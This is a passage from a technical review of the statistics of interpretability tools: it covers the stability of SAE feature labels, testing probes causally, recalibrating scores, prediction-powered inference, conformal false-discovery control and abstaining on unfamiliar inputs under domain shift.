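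Varying size and $k$ separately showed that $k$ was responsible. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 cut the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the size made almost no difference. A higher $k$ also improved the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so a developer who compared SAEs only on reconstruction would choose the less stable one.

Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the cutoff. With a higher $k$, many features rank just above it, and a slight change in wording is enough for another feature to displace them. Paraphrasing deactivated 94% of the active features nearest the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. Training the SAE to keep features ranked above their closest competitors raised the sensitivity of rare features by about nine percentage points.

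A tool's list of the top five concepts has the same kind of cutoff. If the fifth and sixth scores are 0.901 and 0.900, a paraphrase could easily swap them, and readers could see that risk if the tool printed the gap. Some changes under paraphrase are correct, though, because some features track a particular word or construction and should switch off when it disappears. If the label for such a feature describes a meaning, the paraphrase has shown that the label is wrong.

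### Passages written for another feature's name

A feature that fires on everything would pass both tests perfectly. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) controlled for this while using SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B to predict clinical trial outcomes. A language model named each feature and wrote five passages to fit the name. Shen did the same for individual neurons and random directions.

How often a feature fired strongly on passages written to match its name did not distinguish SAE features from neurons or random directions. This was because neurons and random directions also fired strongly 36% to 66% of the time on control passages, which were written for a different feature's name, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE features. Evidence that a feature responds to texts matching its name therefore needs to include the rate for texts matching other names.

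Shen's better measure is the AUROC with which a feature's activity separates passages written for its own name from those written for all the other names. In the main prediction task, SAE features did modestly better, averaging 0.76 against 0.71 for random directions and 0.68 for neurons. Only five of the 810 passages were written for each of the 162 names, so at 0.76 a feature's highest-scoring passages could easily be ones written for other names. A few of those passages may still have fitted the feature's own name, because some names were near-duplicates.

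Shen also asked a language model to use a feature's name to pick out its passages, allowing at most three mistakes in 20. When the test used each feature's strongest passages, 46% of SAE features and 20% of random directions passed. This fits the observation by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to share a theme. When the test also included weakly activating passages, the rates fell to 25% for SAE features and 4% for random directions.

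The comparison favoured the SAE because its features had already passed a similar naming test, while Shen had not screened the neurons or random directions. Even so, fewer than half of the SAE features passed again with new names and new texts. If a library keeps every name that scores well on one small test, many of those names will have passed partly by luck.

### From what a probe reads to what a model uses

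These tests all change the input and measure the probe's score, so none of them shows whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines whether a direction that predicts when a model will give in and change its answer also affects that behaviour. The researchers removed the direction from the activations of three models. In the smallest, Qwen-1.5B, the probe scored 0.632, clearly better than chance under a careful statistical test, but removing the direction did not change the model's behaviour. Removal also had no effect in a second model, where the probe scored 0.710. Only the third model, where the probe scored 0.778, changed its answer less often after the removal, by 4.8 percentage points.

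The paper suggests that weak probes may explain some failed attempts to control models through probe directions, but it does not propose a threshold from only three models. A probe can also be accurate because it picks up a nuisance variable, as the restaurant probes did with food. Removing a restaurant probe's direction might change the model's behaviour through the food half of the score, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the effect to service.

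## Recalibration, error control and abstention

Developers whose tool prints unreliable lists of concepts on new data may not need to retrain its probes. They can adjust the scores, print only the names with strong evidence, or print nothing for texts that look unfamiliar. Each fix depends on an assumption about what has changed, and nearly all need text from the new domain.

### Standardising scores on unlabelled text

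The cheapest repair uses unlabelled text. For each concept $c$, a developer runs the probe on a sample of new texts, computes the mean $m_c$ and standard deviation $d_c$ of its scores, and replaces each score with

$$z_{ic} = \frac{s_{ic}-m_c}{d_c}$$

Subtracting each probe's mean score on the new texts and dividing by its standard deviation removes constant offsets, such as the one that filled the lists for court judgments with the same 20 wrong names. It also gives every probe's scores the same spread. About 400 texts are enough to estimate each mean to within a tenth of a standard deviation.

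However, a probe's average score can also rise because the concept has become common. Suppose again that scores follow $N(0,1)$ when a concept is absent and $N(3,1)$ when it is present. If the concept is present in 0.5% of texts, standardising turns a score of 3 into 2.9. If it is present in 60% of texts, as "court procedure" might be in judgments, the mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 1.78, so a score of 3 becomes 0.7. In a library of 1,000 concepts, about 250 absent ones would then score higher, and the tool would stop reporting the subject most of the documents share.

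The shape of the distribution can help distinguish the two causes. An offset moves every score, while higher prevalence moves only the scores of texts that contain the concept. In this example, an offset of 1.8 would raise the tenth percentile from −1.3 to 0.5, but a prevalence of 60% would raise it only to −0.7. Aligning a low percentile instead of the mean would therefore preserve more of a real increase in prevalence. This alignment stops working when nearly every new text contains the concept, because the whole distribution then moves in either case.

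### Recalibrating on a labelled sample

With some new texts marked for the concept, a developer can fit a formula that turns scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{present}\mid s) = \sigma(a_c\,s+b_c)$$

This method, known as Platt scaling, uses $b_c$ to correct for offsets and prevalence, and $a_c$ to correct for spread. The results are probabilities, so a tool can compare them across concepts. The method assumes that higher scores still make the concept more likely. If $a_c$ is positive, recalibration keeps the texts in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. A "service" probe that partly scores opinions of food will still do so after recalibration.

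Rare concepts require many labelled texts. At a prevalence of 0.5%, 200 random texts contain one positive example on average, too few to fit the formula's two numbers. Labelling 200 texts for each of 10,000 concepts would also take two million judgements. It is more efficient to label mostly high-scoring texts for the concepts that the tool prints most often, though this leaves rarely printed concepts uncorrected. Choosing texts by score does not bias the fit, because the formula describes only how often texts with a given score contain the concept.

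If only the prevalence has changed, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a developer who knows both values can correct a calibrated probability without new labels:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{1-P_{\text{new}}} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}}{1-P_{\text{old}}}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The bank's fraud probe was trained on balanced data, so a calibrated score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. In an inbox where one message in 500 reports fraud, correcting for the lower base rate divides those odds by 499, and the probability falls to 9%. The correction assumes that fraud reports and other messages each look as they did in training. If the inbox also received a new kind of message that resembles a fraud report but isn't one, 9% would be too high.

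### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Developers also need to know how often the tool's labels are right on the new data. Instead of estimating an LLM judge's sensitivity and specificity, an auditor can correct its average verdict directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method that combines a few human checks with many by the judge. If the judge alone checks $N$ labels, and both people and the judge check another $n$, the estimate of precision is

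$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-Y_j)$$

where $f$ is the judge's verdict and $Y$ the human one, with 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the judge's average error. The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 labels. It also accepts 80% of another 200 labels that people check, but people reject 30 of the labels it accepted and accept four that it rejected. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore 13 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 67%, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. The 200 human labels alone would give the same estimate with a margin of 6.5 points. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduces the margin about as much as 80 more human checks would.

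A poor judge can make the result less precise. If this judge had accepted 80% of labels at random, the margin would have grown to 8.6 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting how much weight the automatic verdicts get, which can be zero. In the example, the best weight cuts the margin from 5.5 to 5.2 points. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) cites evidence that such gains are often small in practice, and attributes this partly to predictions being good on some inputs and bad on others.

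The method remains valid when the judge is inaccurate, but it requires the labelled and unlabelled items to come from the same population, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. Human labels on the old data therefore can't correct the judge's labels on the new data. The model making the predictions must also not have been trained on the same human labels. Using data on house prices, Song and colleagues show that reusing training data produces intervals that are too narrow and miss the true value too often. An auditor who rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with 200 human labels, then uses those 200 to measure its error, risks the same problem.

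They also find that every method, including those that use only the human labels, is biased when an item's chance of having a label depends on the missing answer itself. This would happen in an audit if people skipped the labels they found hard to judge and those labels were more often wrong.

### Reweighting old labels

If new labels are unavailable, old ones may still help. Suppose 95% of a developer's labelled texts are patients' letters and 5% are court judgments, while the new collection is 20% letters and 80% judgments. If the label "chronic illness" is right 90% of the time when the tool prints it for a letter and 60% of the time for a judgment, and the tool prints it equally often for both, its precision is 88.5% on the old mixture and 66% on the new one. The developer can estimate the second figure from old labels by weighting each text by

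$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Each letter gets a weight of 0.21 and each judgment a weight of 16.

Reweighting corrects only for covariate shift, and it needs overlap, meaning that every kind of text in the new data must also appear in the old. If the old data contain no judgments, no weight can make up for their absence. Even with overlap, the effective sample can be small. A set of 1,000 labelled texts with these weights carries about as much information as 78 equally weighted ones, because the 50 judgments among them dominate the result.

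Developers usually have to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell old texts from new. If the classifier separates the two almost perfectly, the old and new texts have little overlap for reweighting to use. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, give an example from drug discovery, where chemists test the compounds they already favour, so the tested compounds differ from the untested ones. Weights can correct for this only if recorded properties of the compounds explain the chemists' preference.

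### Limiting the share of wrong names

A tool can set the length of each list, instead of always printing five names, so that the expected share of wrong names stays below a target. Statisticians call this expected share the false discovery rate and count an empty list as having no errors.

A probe that is accurate on average can still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) show the same problem in a model used to find compounds active against HIV, in a collection where only 3% were active. They adjusted the model's outputs so that the set of answers it gave for a compound included the right one 90% of the time. Yet about 80% of the compounds it marked as definitely active were inactive. When they raised the guarantee to 99%, more than 35% of the selections were still wrong. The guarantee was an average over all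 compounds, and the errors were concentrated among the few that the model selected.

A developer can control the errors in a list by using conformal p-values, which are based on how a text's score ranks among the scores of other texts. Applying them to concept labels takes three steps.

1. For each concept $c$, collect $n$ texts known to lack it, from the domain where the tool will run, and record the probe's scores on them.
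2. For a new text, compute

$$p_c = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_{ic}\ge s_c\}}{n+1}$$

3. Sort the p-values of all $m$ concepts from smallest to largest, and find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{q\,k}{m}$$

where $q$ is the target error rate. Print the $k$ concepts with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no $k$ qualifies.

If three of 999 texts without the concept score at least as high as the new text, its p-value is 4/1,000. The third step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For example, a library of ten concepts might have a target of 20% and p-values of 0.005, 0.012, 0.065, 0.07 and six above 0.3. The limits for the four smallest p-values are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The third p-value exceeds its limit, but the tool still prints the first four names because the fourth p-value is within its limit.

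### The cost for a large library

With 33,000 concepts, a target of 10% and five names to report, the limit is

$$\frac{0.1\times 5}{33{,}000}\approx 0.000015$$

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so each concept needs about 66,000 texts that lack it, and even then a reported concept must outscore all of them. Reporting only one name would take about 330,000 texts per concept. With a library of 1,000 concepts, 2,000 texts per concept would be enough to report five names.

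The same collection of texts can supply negatives for every concept, since most concepts are absent from most texts. But somebody has to confirm the absences, which would take about 2.2 billion judgements for this library. Treating unlabelled concepts as absent, as Atlas does, would avoid this work but make the p-values too large. If 0.5% of the 66,000 texts actually contained a concept, there would be 330 high scores among its supposed negatives. A new text with a typical score for the concept would then have a p-value of about 0.0025, and the tool would not report it. Deleting all the high-scoring texts would be worse, because it would also remove those that score high without containing the concept, making the p-values too small.

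Even with unlimited calibration texts, the probes may be too weak. In the earlier model of a 33,000-concept library, about two texts in three would get no names. Leaving those lists empty is reasonable, because only about a quarter of the names in an unfiltered top five would be right. But the conformal method may also cause part of the loss. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) argues that conformal p-values are conservative and often miss items worth selecting, and proposes a method that doesn't use them.

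The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that each user has only one such set, and if it happens to be unrepresentative, the error rate can stay above the target for all later texts. They construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of users, such as 95%. In their experiments, the stronger guarantees sometimes led to fewer detections.

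### Dependence between concepts

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the p-values are independent. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it also holds under a form of positive dependence, in which a high p-value for one item does not make high p-values for the others less likely. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values have this form of dependence when many test items share one calibration set.

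Their result applies to ranking by concept, where one score is applied to many items. It would suit the bank, which wants to select fraud reports from its inbox. With 10,000 messages, 20 selections and a target of 10%, the limit is 0.0002, so about 5,000 calibration messages would be enough.

When one text is tested for a list of concepts, the p-values also depend on each other through the text and the probes. Scores from the probes for "formal language" and "casual conversation" will tend to move in opposite directions, which may violate the condition. Benjamini and Yekutieli's more cautious version of the procedure allows any dependence but divides the error target by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$. For 33,000 concepts, that sum is about 11, so the number of calibration texts needed per concept rises to roughly 725,000.

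Positively related errors can be a problem for readers even when the guarantee holds. A false discovery rate of 10% might mean that every list has a few wrong names, or that nine lists in ten have no errors and the tenth is entirely wrong.

### Why a shift breaks the guarantee

The p-values are valid only if a new text without the concept is exchangeable with the calibration texts, meaning that their scores give no clue to which text is new. The offset example violates this condition. Suppose a developer calibrates the 33,000 probes on the old data, and 20 probes for absent concepts then score 4 points higher on court judgments. About half of those 20 will pass the Benjamini–Hochberg limit on each judgment. The tool will print around 12 names per judgment, of which fewer than one will be correct on average, despite a nominal error rate of 10%.

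Collecting the calibration texts from the new domain restores the guarantee's condition. If that is impossible and the shift is a covariate shift with overlap, Jin and Candès's 2023 paper offers weighted p-values. Leaving out their random treatment of ties, the version for a concept score is

$$p_c = \frac{w(x)+\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[s_{ic}\ge s_c]}{w(x)+\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

A text whose type was rare in the old data has a large $w(x)$, which raises the smallest p-value it can receive. With 1,000 calibration texts of average weight 1, a judgment with a weight of 16 can't get a p-value below 0.016, compared with 0.001 without weights. The tool therefore prints names less readily for unfamiliar kinds of text.

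Jin and Candès also prove that weighting can destroy the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure relies on. Their replacement procedure uses extra p-values to set a threshold for each item, which restores control of the false discovery rate. This method, too, handles many items but only one outcome, so it does not solve the problem of dependence between concepts.

### A guarantee for automatically labelled images

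Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied conformal techniques directly to automatic concept labels. They had GPT-3 list visual concepts for each class of image, then used an object detector to find them. They kept a concept if the detector's confidence passed a threshold they had set on a calibration sample.

Their theorem limits the expected value of three losses, which measure whether the kept concepts resemble the image more than other classes' concepts do, cover the range of concepts listed for the class, and differ from one another. On CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, the first loss was 0.68, under the limit of 0.7, while two earlier methods had losses of 0.88 and 0.99.

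All three losses are calculated from similarities between embeddings, and none measures whether a label is correct. Keeping another concept, even a wrong one, never increases the losses, so keeping every candidate would make them as low as possible. The method removes wrong concepts only because Li and Huai choose the strictest threshold that meets the limits. In one example, this removed the label "yellow eyes" from a bird that did not have them, but the theorem does not bound how often such errors remain.

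The guarantee does not cover new domains either, because it requires the calibration and target images to be exchangeable. Li and Huai took their calibration images from the original training data and their test images from each collection's official test set. They also checked the three limits on the calibration sample, where the choice of threshold makes the limits likely to be met.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

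If a developer has no calibration data that resemble an input, the tool can withhold its list. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a way to recognise such inputs in image classifiers. They trained SAEs on several layers and recorded the average SAE features $\mu_{c,l}$ for each class $c$ and layer $l$. A new image's familiarity is its average similarity to the class that the classifier predicts for it, $\hat c$:

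$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\cos\left(z_l,\;\mu_{\hat c,l}\right)$$

Here $z_l$ contains the image's SAE features at layer $l$, and $|L|$ is the number of layers. The familiar images came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives results for a vision transformer, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Share wrongly accepted |
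|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.986 | 3.5% |
| Textures | 0.953 | 20.2% |
| NINCO | 0.873 | 47.8% |
| SSB-Hard | 0.726 | 83.8% |
| Average of eight collections | 0.924 | 26.4% |

The method had the best average of the eight that Karmacharya and colleagues compared on this model, but it accepted most of the images in SSB-Hard, whose classes are close to ImageNet's. Checking earlier layers as well as the last one also helped, because some changes, such as image corruption, were easier to detect there. A tool that checks familiarity only at the layer its probes use could miss such changes.

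The same study gives direct evidence that automatic concept labels become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. The vision-language model GPT-5.5 both named the SAE features, based on the ImageNet images that activated them most, and judged whether the names of the strongest features fitted 200 familiar and 400 unfamiliar images. The names fitted unfamiliar images less often, especially in later layers. GPT-5.5 was instructed to reject a name only if it clearly did not apply, so the agreement rates probably overstate how often the names fit.

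Whether abstention is worthwhile depends on how accurate the remaining labels are and how many inputs still get one. Suppose half of a tool's inputs are unfamiliar, and its labels are right 80% of the time on familiar inputs and 40% on unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's.

| Detector | Share of inputs answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
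| As good as the average above | 61% | 71% |
| As good as on SSB-Hard | 89% | 61% |

A developer can test whether withholding answers on unfamiliar inputs helps by sorting labelled data from most to least familiar, then plotting precision for the most familiar 10%, 20% and so on. If the curve is flat, withholding answers makes the tool less useful without improving precision. Karmacharya and colleagues report how well they detected unfamiliar images, but they do not report this curve and did not test text. A probe may also label unfamiliar inputs correctly, for example in a language that was absent from its calibration data.

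A tool can send doubtful inputs to a check that uses more compute instead of abstaining. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful prompts in *Beyond Linear Probes*. When a linear probe's score was not close to 0 or 1, they added terms that multiply activations together, stopping once it was. This matched the accuracy of using all the terms every time and took only slightly more compute than the linear probe.

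The approach can't catch errors that the probe makes with high confidence, because it would stop at the first stage, before the extra terms could correct them. On one model, the linear probe's F1 was 0.978 on validation data from the training collection and 0.880 on the separate test set. Using all the extra terms raised the test F1 to only 0.889.

Familiarity scores also can't detect a change in what a concept means. For example, a financial firm may count risky investment advice as "harmful" when the probe's makers did not. The probe will miss this advice even if it scores as familiar. The firm would have to label examples under its own definition to discover the problem.
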